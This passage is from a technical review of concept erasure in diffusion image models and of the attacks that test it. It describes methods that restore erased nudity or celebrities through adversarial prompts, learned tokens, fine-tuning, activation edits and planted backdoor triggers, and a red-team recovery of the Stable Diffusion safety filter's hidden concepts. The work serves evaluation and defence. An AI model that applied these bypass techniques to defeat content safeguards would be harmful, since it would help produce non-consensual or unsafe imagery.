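| UCE | 13.5% | 23.2% | 98.5% |
| MACE | 8.5% | 10.5% | 97.4% |

Concept Ablation scores best at preserving other objects because it changed almost nothing. Kumari and colleagues designed it for styles and individual characters, such as Grumpy Cat, and it may work poorly on whole categories. Any preservation score should be reported with the matching erasure score, and many papers combine the two in a harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low.

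Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, made it much faster to erase many concepts at once. They argue that methods like UCE do needless damage because adding arbitrary changes to a matrix alters the angles between its columns. In an experiment with a few pictures of cats, halving all the weights in the key and value matrices made little difference. Rotating the columns together changed the cat into something else, while rotating each column separately ruined the picture. They concluded that the concept depends on the columns' direction and general image quality depends on the angles between them, though this experiment is weak evidence for a general claim.

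Their method, OCE, therefore multiplies the old matrix by an orthogonal matrix, which can rotate or reflect vectors but never changes their lengths or the angles between them. A standard matrix decomposition finds the best such matrix in a single step. In the two-number case above, no rotation or reflection could meet both conditions, because the angle between c and p is 53 degrees and the angle between v and p is 37 degrees, so OCE would have to compromise between erasing c and preserving p. With many concepts, it moves the erased ones as a group towards the space spanned by their substitutes, instead of matching each concept to its own substitute. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the result can lie somewhere between the erased concept and its intended replacement.

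They erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested about 500 pictures each of the erased celebrities and of 100 others. The last column shows the Fréchet inception distance on everyday captions (lower is better).

| Method | Erased celebrities recognised | Other celebrities recognised | Time (seconds) | Distance on everyday captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.2% | 97.5% | – | – |
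| Concept Ablation | 0.8% | 11.1% | 5,400 | 18.3 |
| ESD | 18.8% | 24.2% | 1,800 | 17.2 |
| UCE | 58.7% | 76.8% | 2.1 | 28.1 |
| MACE | 8.0% | 91.6% | 1,800 | 20.9 |
| SPEED | 5.2% | 92.7% | 5.0 | 18.4 |
| OCE | 3.4% | 94.4% | 4.3 | 18.3 |

OCE took 4.3 seconds on one data-centre GPU, about 400 times faster than MACE, and gave better results. UCE was even faster but left most of the celebrities recognisable. SPEED, another closed-form method, came close to OCE's results, and with 500 pictures per group, the difference could be due to chance. SPEED's time excludes some preparation that OCE does not need.

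Kim and Qi report that EMCID, which combines training with a closed-form update, works at an even larger scale, handling over 1,000 edits at once.

### Moving to transformers

All of these results come from U-Nets. UCE requires a fixed vector c for each concept and a matrix that acts only on the text, and the shared attention layers of FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 do not provide both. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) says UCE applies to any architecture with linear cross-attention projections, which excludes these transformers.

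One workaround is to edit the layers through which the text enters the transformer. Sun and colleagues did this with OCE on FLUX.1-dev. In the pictures they show, the edited model no longer draws Mickey Mouse but still draws Pikachu and Snoopy. Their main comparisons with other methods use Stable Diffusion 1.4.

The change from noise to velocity is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025), a study of offensive text in generated pictures, calls ESD fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3 because of its flow-matching scheduler. But the ESD target has the same form for velocities:

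$$v_{\text{target}}=v(z_t,\varnothing)-\eta\left[v(z_t,c)-v(z_t,\varnothing)\right]$$

This follows from ε = z_t + (1 − t)v, because the target's coefficients, 1 + η and −η, add up to one. The published ESD code may not run on Stable Diffusion 3, but nothing in the mathematics prevents a version that does.

EraseAnything erases concepts from FLUX by solving two nested problems, according to *FlowErase-OPD* (2026), a paper on another method for flow-matching models. The inner problem is to erase the concept, using the ESD loss on velocities and a penalty on the image's attention to the concept's tokens. The outer problem is to protect unrelated concepts. The changes go into a LoRA, so the original weights need not change. The attention penalty adapts an idea from U-Net methods such as MACE to the shared attention of a transformer, where the software must first locate the concept's tokens.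 A successor, *EraseAnything++* (2026), also targets rectified-flow transformers.

### Switching off internal features

The methods so far give little insight into what they change inside the network. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) looks for the parts of the network's activity that correspond to a concept, then suppresses them during image generation without changing the weights.

They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a vector of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

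$$f=\text{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\right),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}f+b$$

Here x is the vector of 1,280 activations at one position in the picture, taken after one of the U-Net's cross-attention blocks. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The autoencoder is trained without concept labels, on activations from all denoising steps, to make x̂ as close to x as possible.

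To erase a concept, the software compares each feature's share of the total activation in pictures of the concept with its share in other pictures. A large difference marks a feature as specific to the concept. In most denoising steps, fewer than two features on average were enough to identify an object. During generation, the software multiplies these features by a negative number wherever they are unusually active, then passes the rebuilt activations to the next block. Because there are few features, a developer can check on example pictures whether a feature for butterflies responds to butterflies before blocking it.

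Cywiński and Deja tested the method on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects. They took the results for the other methods from the benchmark's paper. The "removed" columns of the table show how often a classifier failed to find the erased concept, and the "kept" columns show how often it found a concept that should have stayed. SalUn fine-tunes only the weights that matter most for the concept.

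| Method | Style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% | 92.2% | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| Concept Ablation | 60.8% | 96.0% | 92.7% | 46.7% | 90.1% | 82.0% |
| UCE | 98.4% | 60.2% | 47.7% | 94.3% | 39.4% | 34.7% |
| SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| SAeUron | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.1% | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% |

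SAeUron was clearly the best on styles and came second to SalUn on objects. However, its autoencoders were trained on prompts covering all the benchmark's styles and objects. Cywiński and Deja report lower accuracy for concepts missing from an autoencoder's training data, so a developer would have to anticipate which concepts people will want to remove. The method also makes generation about 10% slower. Anyone who downloads the model can delete the autoencoder, just as they can delete a safety filter, so the method suits a hosted service better than an open release.

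*Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) describes a follow-up method, SAEParate, which adds a training signal that groups features by concept. This should make it easier to suppress one concept without affecting another.

UCE scores surprisingly poorly in this table. In its designers' own test, the edited model still drew 79.8% of the other objects correctly, twice the share here. The benchmark uses a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on the 50 styles and 20 objects, and that version may react differently to an edit.

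The length of the preserved list can also explain such gaps. Lu and colleagues measured a Fréchet inception distance of 77.7 after erasing 100 artists with UCE, while the UCE study reported 15.1 for 100 artists. The UCE study preserved 900 other artists. Lu and colleagues preserved only 100 other people in their celebrity test, and if they also preserved only 100 artists in their artist test, much of the difference may come from the shorter list.

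### Damage to neighbouring concepts

Most papers check preservation by generating pictures from captions in MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and measuring image quality and how well the pictures match the captions. The celebrity results show that this check can miss serious damage. ESD had a slightly better Fréchet inception distance than OCE on everyday captions (17.2 compared with 18.3), but only 24.2% of its pictures of celebrities it should have kept were still recognisable. Everyday captions rarely name celebrities, so they barely test the model's ability to draw them.

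Quality scores can also stay level while the pictures change. The UCE study compared pictures from the edited and original models, using the same prompt and starting noise. LPIPS, a measure of visual difference, rose from 0.05 after one artist was erased to 0.30 after 100, although the quality score hardly changed. This may not matter to a user who wants good pictures, but it would to someone who needs to reproduce earlier work.

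In the worked matrix, the calculation itself holds the concepts on the preserved list in place, so a stricter test would check concepts that are close to the erased ones but on neither list. Gandikota and colleagues included such artists in their tests of UCE and found less change than with the fine-tuning methods.

Face recognition is also an imperfect test of erasure, because a program fails to recognise a celebrity if the picture shows no face. Lu and colleagues found that after ESD had erased 100 celebrities, many prompts for them no longer produced a person. Someone who asks for a portrait of an erased politician might reasonably expect a portrait of somebody else, which an anchor such as "a person" would provide.

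A method can also remove too little. *CRCE* (2025) criticises ESD for removing the named concept without considering related ones. Erasing "dog" should presumably also remove puppies but leave wolves, and no formula can make that distinction unless the developer specifies it. In Lu and colleagues' tests, UCE left automobiles recognisable in only 4.7% of pictures, but using synonyms in the prompts raised this to 37.3%.

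Damage can also build up when removal requests arrive over months. In the UCE paper's experiments, ESD harmed the model more when it erased artists one after another. When Cywiński and Deja removed six styles in sequence, the methods they compared with their own lost more of the remaining styles and objects with each step. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) addresses this problem.

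### One character or all violence

A single character such as Mickey Mouse is a convenient concept to erase. Most prompts for him will include his name, which has few synonyms, and there is an obvious substitute for him. A developer can list similar characters, such as Snoopy, and check that the model can still generate them.

ESD has trouble with broader concepts because it can remove an object's most distinctive detail and leave the rest. When used to erase "church", it often removed only the crosses and left the building, and a classifier still labeled 54.2% of the pictures as churches. When used to erase "parachute", it removed the ribs of the canopy.

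Nudity is broader still, since it has many names and often appears in images whose prompts use none of them. To remove it with MACE, Lu and colleagues erased four words: "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual". Over all the I2P prompts, the number of exposed body parts found by a detector fell from 743 to 111, of which 39 were feet. Exposed female breasts fell from 266 to 16. The reductions are large but incomplete, and they were measured on plain prompts that nobody had written to get around the edit. Some later methods train against prompts written for that purpose.

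Violence may be the hardest concept to erase, because it often depends on how the things in an image relate to each other. Friedrich and colleagues suggested that a model can assemble a violent scene from harmless parts. If so, erasing the word "violence" leaves the model able to draw all of those parts. Erasing knives as well would spoil pictures of cooking. Sun and colleagues list concepts that depend on relations and combinations as a limitation of their method.

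The evidence that concept erasure removes violent content is thinner than the lists of erased words suggest. Gandikota and colleagues used UCE to erase many sensitive concepts at once, including violence, cruelty and weapons. But their main comparison with ESD-u counts the images flagged by a nudity detector, which doesn't measure whether the model still generates violent images.

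## Testing whether a removed concept is gone

Researchers usually test erasure by giving the edited model plain prompts for the concept and counting how often a detector finds it in the images. A low count may mean that the edit destroyed the model's knowledge of the concept, so that no input can bring it back. It may also mean that the edit only cut the link between the usual words and that knowledge, so that the model can still draw the concept from other inputs.

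A user who types "Van Gogh" and gets some other style would not know whether the model has lost Van Gogh's style or only stopped producing it for that prompt. The difference matters more to a developer who publishes the weights, because people who download a model can do much more with it than type prompts.

### What each explanation predicts

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) derives different predictions from the two explanations. (Its lead author, Kevin Lu, is not the Lu who led the work on MACE.) If an edit destroys the knowledge, the concept should stay absent under every test, and the model is likely to get worse at drawing similar concepts. A prompt for the concept should produce much the same replacement each time, because it still guides the model towards the concept and the model draws the nearest thing it can. If an edit only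 cuts the path from the prompt to the knowledge, other cues should bring the concept back, and similar concepts should mostly survive. The replacements should vary, because the prompt no longer guides the model towards anything specific.

Lu and colleagues checked the replacements by gradually increasing the strength of several edits. Gradient ascent makes the concept less likely by running training in reverse. The task-vector method first trains the model to draw the concept more often, then moves the weights in the opposite direction. Both methods often converged on a single replacement, while ESD gave more varied pictures, which suggests that ESD mostly blocks the route from the prompt to the concept. They acknowledge that this test can be misleading, because an edit that only blocks that route can also give consistent replacements. UCE could do this by design, since it maps the erased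 words to a substitute the developer chooses.

### Altered prompts

Some tests change only the prompt. Ring-A-Bell searches for text that carries the concept's meaning without its name, and can do this without access to the edited model. UnlearnDiffAtk optimizes a prompt against the edited model, so it needs the model's weights. If either method succeeds, some prompt can still make the edited model produce the concept. If both fail, the concept may be gone, or the search may have been too weak to find such a prompt.

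Published results for the same attack on the same erasure method differ widely. In *AEGIS*, a study of more robust erasure, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report that UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity from an ESD-edited model on 76.1% of prompts. Tae and colleagues report 3.5% for ESD on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Part of the gap comes from the prompts and detectors. The AEGIS prompts always produced nudity in the original model, and they still did so 20.4% of the time after ESD, before any attack. Tae and colleagues used I2P prompts and counted only explicit nudity, which appeared 0.7% of the time without an attack.

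UnlearnDiffAtk may also have worked badly in the second study. Averaged over six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, it produced nudity 6.1% of the time, less than the 8.6% that Tae and colleagues got from the unaltered prompts. Its low success rate is therefore poor evidence that the erasure methods work. Ring-A-Bell did somewhat better, averaging 13.0% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 20.4% on FLUX.1-dev.

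### Learned tokens and unfinished pictures

In 2023, Minh Pham and colleagues searched for vectors instead of words, using Textual Inversion to learn a new token for an erased concept without changing the model's weights. A learned vector doesn't have to match any word, so it can give the model an input that no typed prompt can.

Lu and colleagues repeated this test on seven erasure methods with ten objects and three artistic styles, and added tests of their own. In one, the original model carried out the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model finished the picture. In another, they added extra noise during generation to make the model explore more possible pictures. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier found the erased concept. The last column shows how often it found unrelated concepts that the edit should have preserved.

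| Method | Plain prompt | UnlearnDiffAtk | Learned token | Unfinished picture | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 26.8% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 21.0% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 16.6% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 7.2% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 10.3% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
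| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

With plain prompts, all seven methods appear to have removed the concept. But a learned token restored it in 71.2% of the pictures from the UCE-edited model, close to the unedited model's 78% in the same study. UCE and ESD-x, which change only the cross-attention layers where the prompt enters, were the easiest to reverse. Gradient ascent was the hardest to reverse overall, but it damaged unrelated concepts the most. Both results match the predictions.

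Textual Inversion also works for objects a model has never seen, so a recovered concept could come from the pictures rather than from the weights. The low recovery rate for gradient ascent shows that a learned token can't always reproduce a concept from the pictures. But gradient ascent also made the model worse at drawing other things, which may partly explain the low rate.

The test with unfinished pictures has a similar problem, because the original model's early denoising steps already fix much of the layout. When the original model did 5 steps instead of 10, the rate for STEREO was only 3.2%. The noise test is more convincing because it gives the model no information about the concept. However, Lu and colleagues ran it several times and kept the picture that CLIP rated closest to the concept, so its rates are higher than a single attempt would give.

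They also masked part of a picture of the concept and had each model fill the gap. A classifier then found the concept in 62% to 69% of the results, even after gradient ascent. These rates are weak evidence that the models retained the concept, because the classifier also saw the unmasked part of the picture.

### Recovery without any text

In *TINA*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave edited models an empty prompt and searched for starting noise from which the models would generate a given picture of the erased concept. The models regenerated erased concepts, and the researchers concluded that current erasure methods cut the link between text and image but leave the visual knowledge in place.

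*TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) then found a serious flaw in this reasoning. An unrestricted search could make even an untrained network with random weights reproduce the target, so resemblance to the target doesn't prove that the model knows the concept.

They addressed this by checking whether the latents along the way look like those of normal generation. The rule for mixing picture and noise implies an expected size for a latent at each step:

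$$\mathbb{E}\lVert z_t\rVert^2=\bar\alpha_t\lVert z_0\rVert^2+(1-\bar\alpha_t)\,d$$

Here d is the number of entries in the latent. False reconstructions tend to pass through latents far smaller than this, so TINA+ penalises them. The researchers report that the penalty suppressed the false reconstructions, while the test still recovered concepts from models edited with a range of the twelve methods they evaluated.

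A random network is a weak control, though. A stricter one would be a working model trained without the concept, because a model that draws faces well might be able to rebuild the face of someone it has never seen if given a target picture.

### Training the concept back in

Someone with the weights can also train the erased model further. Tae and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with six erasure methods on two architectures. They used the original model's pictures to train each erased model to respond to the concept as the original does. On FLUX.1-dev, explicit nudity appeared 7.60% of the time on average before this training and 50.47% afterwards. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average went from 8.60% to 40.29%. The rate rose for every method on both models.

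After retraining, MACE had the lowest rate of the six methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, at 20.0%, and the highest on FLUX, at 58.3%. Its designers built it for a U-Net, and Tae and colleagues adapted methods themselves where no version existed for an architecture, so the FLUX figure may reflect the adaptation as much as the method.

The attack assumes access to both the erased weights and the original model. Someone who has the original has little reason to repair the erased copy, so the experiment is more useful as a measurement than as an example of a likely attack. If the concept returns, the experiment also doesn't show whether it survived the edit or the model relearned it during training, because the original model supplies what the erased one is supposed to have lost.

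### Concepts that return by accident

Training on pictures that don't show the erased concept avoids this ambiguity. In *Unstable Unlearning* (2024), Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues erased concepts from Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned the models on other material, as an ordinary user might. After erasing 100 celebrities, for example, they trained on pictures of different celebrities, and the models could often generate the erased ones again. The new pictures could not have taught the models what an erased celebrity such as Jennifer Aniston looks like, so that knowledge must still have been in the weights.

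The table shows the share of pictures in which a detector found the erased celebrities, three erased kinds of object, or unsafe content, before and after fine-tuning. It covers five of the seven methods tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Method | Celebrities: before | After | Objects: before | After | Unsafe content: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% | 54.7% | 84.0% |
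| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% | 83.1% | 91.3% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% | 31.7% | 87.6% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% | 27.5% | 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 64.9% | 67.0% |

Fine-tuning almost completely undid ESD on celebrities and objects. It barely changed UCE's results, but on unsafe content UCE had removed little that could return. UCE's score on celebrities also conflicts with the 58.7% that Sun and colleagues measured after using it to erase 100 celebrities, so the two studies evidently applied it differently.

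Suriyakumar and colleagues found that concepts erased with UCE didn't return when they fine-tuned the model with a LoRA, and returned only a little when they changed every weight. This stability is surprising, because learned tokens recovered concepts from UCE more easily than from any other method in Lu and colleagues' tests. The two results are compatible if UCE leaves the knowledge in place but blocks access to it in a way that ordinary training doesn't undo. Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that UCE holds up because it maps the concept directly to a more general one, such as "a person".

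To explain the effect, they analysed a simplified linear model. In it, some of the concept returns whenever the directions in which fine-tuning changes the weights overlap with the erased concept. The two-number example used earlier for UCE shows how this can happen. That edit sent the erased concept c = (1, 0) to (0, 1), and as a side effect moved its neighbour q = (0.8, 0.6) to (0.45, 0.95). Suppose that a user trains the model until q has its old output again. Because q has length 1, the smallest change to W that does this is

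$$\Delta W=(q-Wq)\,q^{\top}$$

This also changes the output for c, by

$$\Delta W\,c=(q-Wq)(q^{\top}c)=0.8\begin{pmatrix}0.35\\-0.35\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.28\\-0.28\end{pmatrix}$$

The output for c is now (0.28, 0.72), more than a quarter of the way back to the original (1, 0), although the user never trained on c. The output would have stayed the same only if the neighbour had been at right angles to c. Real networks are not linear, so neither the example nor the researchers' proof shows how much of a concept will return in practice.

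The fine-tuning pictures came from the same domain as the erased concept, such as other celebrities or other objects. Overlap is most likely in these cases, so the results may overstate the risk for someone who trains on landscapes. But recovery could take very little training. After MACE erased ten celebrities, 20 training steps on 250 pictures were enough.

Erased concepts sometimes appeared in images even when the prompt didn't mention them. After cars had been erased and the model fine-tuned, a prompt for an airplane could produce a car. This happened in at least one test each with ESD, UCE, MACE and a method called SDD.

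### Looking inside the edited model

Two audits from 2026 test for what remains of an erased concept without changing the prompt or the weights. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, the tool behind the SAeUron erasure method, to look for features that responded to a concept in the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 but less strongly after erasure. They then added the missing activity back while the edited model generated a picture, and compared the results with those from equally strong changes to random features.

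A few dozen features were often enough to bring back a removed concept. They brought back cats in 76% of test pictures after UCE and nudity in 59%, compared with 0% and 5% for random features. ESD-u, which changes the U-Net more broadly than ESD-x, was harder to reverse. Cats returned in 10% of pictures after ESD-u and 74% after ESD-x. Little came back for most styles and copyrighted characters. Monet's style never returned and Pikachu rarely did, although Seurat's style returned in 78% of pictures after UCE.

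These rates are somewhat optimistic because the researchers tried two ways of choosing where to intervene and reported whichever gave the stronger result on the test pictures. The detector also accepted some pictures that had only the texture or parts of the concept. After erasure with SDErasure, random features produced bicycles 44% of the time, so the 81% recovery rate is weaker evidence than it seems. Failing to recover Monet's style doesn't prove that it is gone, because a different intervention might work, and the detector recognised the style in only 47% of the original model's pictures.

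Shi and colleagues also point out that the added activity comes from the original model, so the edited model may be building the concept from information they supplied. Their results show that the edited model can still turn that information into a picture of a cat, but not that it retains its own information about what a cat looks like.

Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, asks how far the edited model would have to depart from its normal behaviour to draw the concept. If E is the event that the finished picture shows the concept, the quantity of interest is

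$$B(E)=-\ln P(E)$$

This barrier is higher for rarer concepts. A concept that appears in 16.4% of pictures has a barrier of 1.8, and one that appears in 1.4% has a barrier of 4.3. Counting pictures becomes impractical when the concept is very rare, so Zhu estimates the barrier by adding small pushes during denoising and searching for the smallest total push that makes the concept appear. In theory, this minimum equals B(E). Two independent detectors must agree that the concept has appeared.

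To check the estimates, Zhu generated 1,500 pictures from each edited version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used other detectors to count how often the concept appeared. SLD, listed in the table, steers sampling without changing the weights.

| Method, erasing nudity | Estimated barrier | Pictures with nudity |
|---|---|---|
| SLD | near zero | 85.5% |
| UCE | 3.9 | 16.4% |
| ESD | 75.5 | 9.8% |
| RECE | 224.5 | 1.4% |

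The barrier estimates rank the models in the right order, but they are far too large. A barrier of 224.5 would mean fewer than one nude picture in 10⁹⁷, while Zhu counted about one in 70, so Zhu claims only that the ranking is correct. Across 18 combinations of concept and method, higher barriers went with lower leakage (a rank correlation of −0.76, where −1 would be perfect). In all 18 comparisons between two methods on the same concept, the method with the higher barrier leaked less. But 11 of those comparisons involved SLD, which barely suppressed the concepts in this test, so it was easy to rank.

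The audit can also guide repairs. Zhu used the pushes that revived a concept to decide what else to remove from the weights. After this repair, the UCE model's nudity rate fell from 16.2% to zero in 1,500 pictures, while random edits of the same size didn't help. The true rate could still be as high as about 0.2%.

Erasure results also depend heavily on the set-up. In Zhu's counts, the UCE model produced recognisable churches in 85.9% of pictures, compared with 8.4% in the original UCE study.

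### Backdoors that survive erasure

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model that survives later concept erasure. Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Not Forgotten*, tied a meaningless trigger word to a concept and then erased the concept. In their scenario, someone publishes the backdoored model and a well-meaning third party later removes harmful concepts from it. After erasure, the concept's ordinary name no longer produces it, but the trigger often still does.

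The tests covered ESD, UCE and MACE, as well as RECE, Receler and AdvUnlearn, which were designed to resist attacks. The trigger for the strongest backdoor, which alters layers throughout the U-Net, restored erased objects in 71.6% of cases on average and up to 94.4%, and erased celebrities in up to 82.5%. An attacker who could only add mislabelled pictures to the training data still succeeded in up to 80.2% of cases for celebrities and 92.7% for objects. Poisoned pictures made up 1% of the data in that test, a far larger share than most people could place in a web-scale collection.

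This is further evidence that erasure often leaves the knowledge in place, since a trigger can only work if the model still has the concept. Developers can search for synonyms and related phrases, but they are unlikely to find a trigger that is a random string, because its only connection to the concept is the one the attacker planted. Braun and colleagues suggest using such backdoors as a stress test for new erasure methods.

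### Erasure trained against attacks

Several newer methods include attacks in the erasure process. AdvUnlearn alternates between two steps. It first looks for the altered prompt c* that best restores the concept in the current model, then trains the model to suppress the concept for that prompt as well. In simplified form, the second step minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c^*)-\epsilon_{\text{target}}\rVert^2\,\right]$$

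where ε_target is the prediction that the erased model should make, as in ESD. The search then starts again, because the new weights have different weak points. RACE also trains against adversarial inputs. STEREO searches for many such prompts first and then erases the concept in a second stage. RECE brings the idea to UCE by finding vectors that would restore the concept and editing those out too, without any training.

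The AEGIS study argues that such methods still cover too little of a concept. Erasing "nudity" from Stable Diffusion with ESD strongly changed the model's predictions for "nudity" and "naked", but had much less effect on "sexual", "erotic" and "impure". Li and colleagues therefore search for a vector near the centre of the whole group and use it to set the erasure target. With this change, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate fell from 76.1% to 26.1% against ESD, and from 64.8% to 5.6% against AdvUnlearn. The AdvUnlearn figures come from a competing team, which may not have used that method's best settings.

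Making erasure more robust usually lowers picture quality. In Lu and colleagues' tests, STEREO resisted learned tokens far better than UCE but did much more damage to unrelated concepts. In *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026) give the example of an edit that removes garbage trucks but also removes tow trucks. Their method, PARSE, removes newly found triggers only when this doesn't conflict with concepts it is meant to keep. AEGIS tries to limit the damage by keeping the weights close to the original and adjusting that correction when it would undo the erasure. Li and colleagues report image quality as good as or better than that of earlier robust methods.

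Saha and colleagues also propose a single score for both goals. If A is the attack's success rate in percent and F is the Fréchet inception distance, the score is the harmonic mean of

$$a=1-\frac{A}{100}\qquad\text{and}\qquad b=\frac{1}{1+\ln(1+F)}$$

This discourages developers from reporting only the better number, but it also fixes a trade-off between resisting attacks and keeping the distance low that not everyone would accept. A model with a distance of 15 that attackers defeat half the time scores 0.35, the same as a model with a distance of 42.5 that they never defeat. A developer who wants to prevent sexual pictures of real people might choose the second, while an illustrator would probably choose the first.

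### Why old attacks are a weak test

A method trained against UnlearnDiffAtk should do well against it, but that result is little evidence that the method will withstand other attacks. In Lu and colleagues' tests, RECE largely withstood UnlearnDiffAtk, but a learned token restored the concept in more than half of its pictures. STEREO did well against both attacks, yet the concept returned in about a fifth of pictures when the original model ran the first ten steps. Braun and colleagues' planted triggers got past methods that search for alternative prompts, because none of those methods had trained against planted triggers.

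Old attacks may also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence, as UnlearnDiffAtk apparently did in Tae and colleagues' tests. A more informative test lets the attacker study the new defence and design an attack for it. Developers of erasure methods rarely have much incentive to run such a test well, since a successful attack would make their own method look worse. Even a good test covers only the attacks its designers thought of, and someone who has downloaded a model can wait for better attacks, as a forger can with pictures protected by Glaze.

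### Hosted services and open weights

On a hosted service, most users can only send prompts. If no prompt they are likely to find restores the concept, it may not matter much that the weights still contain it. The company can also filter requests, watch for repeated attempts and replace the model when someone finds a new attack. Tests with altered prompts and large counts of ordinary output, like Zhu's, are more relevant here than tests that retrain the model. The ordinary prompts need to come from more than one benchmark, because SLD leaked nudity on 14.1% of I2P's sexual prompts, where the wording is indirect, and on 85.5% of explicit ones.

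Some services give users more access to the model. A service that edits uploaded pictures lets users supply visual cues. If a company offers fine-tuning, a customer could restore an erased concept by accident, so the company would have to test the model again after each customer's training.

When a model's weights are open, erasure has to withstand more than prompts, because users can add learned tokens, change the sampling, alter activations or train the model, and the publisher can neither see nor stop them. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, users can also download the original, unedited model. Erasure is more useful when a developer applies it before the first release and never publishes the unedited model, since several of the strongest tests above rely on having it.

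Suriyakumar and colleagues ask who is responsible when a user fine-tunes a supposedly safe model and an erased concept returns. The developer could reasonably be held responsible for knowledge that the edit left in the model. Deliberate retraining is different, because a user can teach the model the concept again with new pictures even if the edit removed it completely.

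## Filters, guided sampling and preference training

A company that hosts an image model can refuse a prompt, steer the sampling or withhold the finished picture, all without changing the model's weights. It can also train the model to prefer safe pictures. This safeguard changes the weights, so it stays in place when someone downloads them.

### Filtering prompts

The simplest filter searches a prompt for forbidden words. It takes about a millisecond and is easy to update, but it misses a prompt that describes a murder without using any of those words.

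Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Guard*, kept the list but compared meanings instead of spellings. Their software takes the vectors that the model's own text encoder produces for a prompt and passes them through a small cross-attention layer, once for each listed concept. The concept supplies the queries and the prompt's tokens supply the keys and values. For the concept "murder", the layer should therefore take most of its information from the last word of "a man gets murdered". The software blocks the prompt if

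$$\max_{c}\ \cos\left(h_c,\,h_{p,c}\right)>\tau$$

Here h_c is the vector for concept c, h_{p,c} is the layer's output for the prompt and that concept, and τ is a threshold.

For training data, a language model wrote prompts about 578 harmful concepts and then rewrote each prompt without the harm, turning "a man gets murdered" into "a man gets kissed". Training moves the harmful prompt towards its concept and the harmless version away from it. A service's owner can later add a concept, such as the name of a new president, without retraining.

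The table gives the share of prompts that each filter classified correctly. Half of the prompts were harmful, so guessing would score 50%.

| Filter | Harmful prompts name the concept | They use synonyms | They use adversarial text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 80.5% | 54.9% | 58.7% |
| Language model | 74.7% | 76.4% | 86.7% |
| Latent Guard | 86.8% | 82.8% | 82.9% |

Latent Guard did almost as well on 145 concepts outside its training data. It took about one millisecond per prompt, compared with 383 for the language model. Its accuracy was lower on prompts written by people, at 79.4% on the Unsafe Diffusion set and 70.1% on I2P prompts mixed with harmless captions. The tests used CLIP's text encoder, so a model such as FLUX, which also uses T5, would need a version trained for both.

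GuardT2I, another learned filter, uses a language model to translate the encoder's vectors back into ordinary words. An adversarial prompt may look like gibberish, but its vectors must carry the forbidden meaning for the image model to draw it. GuardT2I then checks the translation for forbidden words and for suspicious differences from what the user typed.

### Filtering pictures

The first releases of Stable Diffusion came with a safety checker that examines the finished picture. It turns the picture into a CLIP vector and measures the cosine similarity between that vector and 17 stored ones, each computed from the name of an unwanted concept. If any similarity exceeds that concept's threshold, the software replaces the picture with a black one. If the picture resembles any of three further vectors, the checker lowers all 17 thresholds by 0.01. For example, the threshold for "nude" is 0.19,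 so a picture with a similarity of 0.185 to that concept normally passes, but the checker blocks it if it also matches one of the three extra vectors.

The developers published the vectors without the words behind them. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) searched for the words by running long lists of candidates through CLIP and looking for exact matches. They identified 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and came close on the other two. All 17 concerned nudity or sex, and the three extra ones described children. The list didn't cover violence, and the checker let through pictures of people being killed.

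The filter also missed some sexual pictures. When a prompt placed a naked man on a billboard above a street, about half of the explicit pictures passed because the harmless parts of the scene moved the picture's vector away from "nude". The developers told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the words the filter checked for to spare users explicit language. The researchers replied that this secrecy had kept app developers from noticing that the filter didn't cover violence and adding one that did.

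A list of concepts is a poor way to detect violence, for the same reason that violence is hard to erase. *USD* (2025) instead extracts the objects in a picture and the relations between them, then classifies the relations. Its reported F1 scores, averaged over three kinds of scene, are nearly twice those of earlier methods.

### Rare harmful prompts and false alarms

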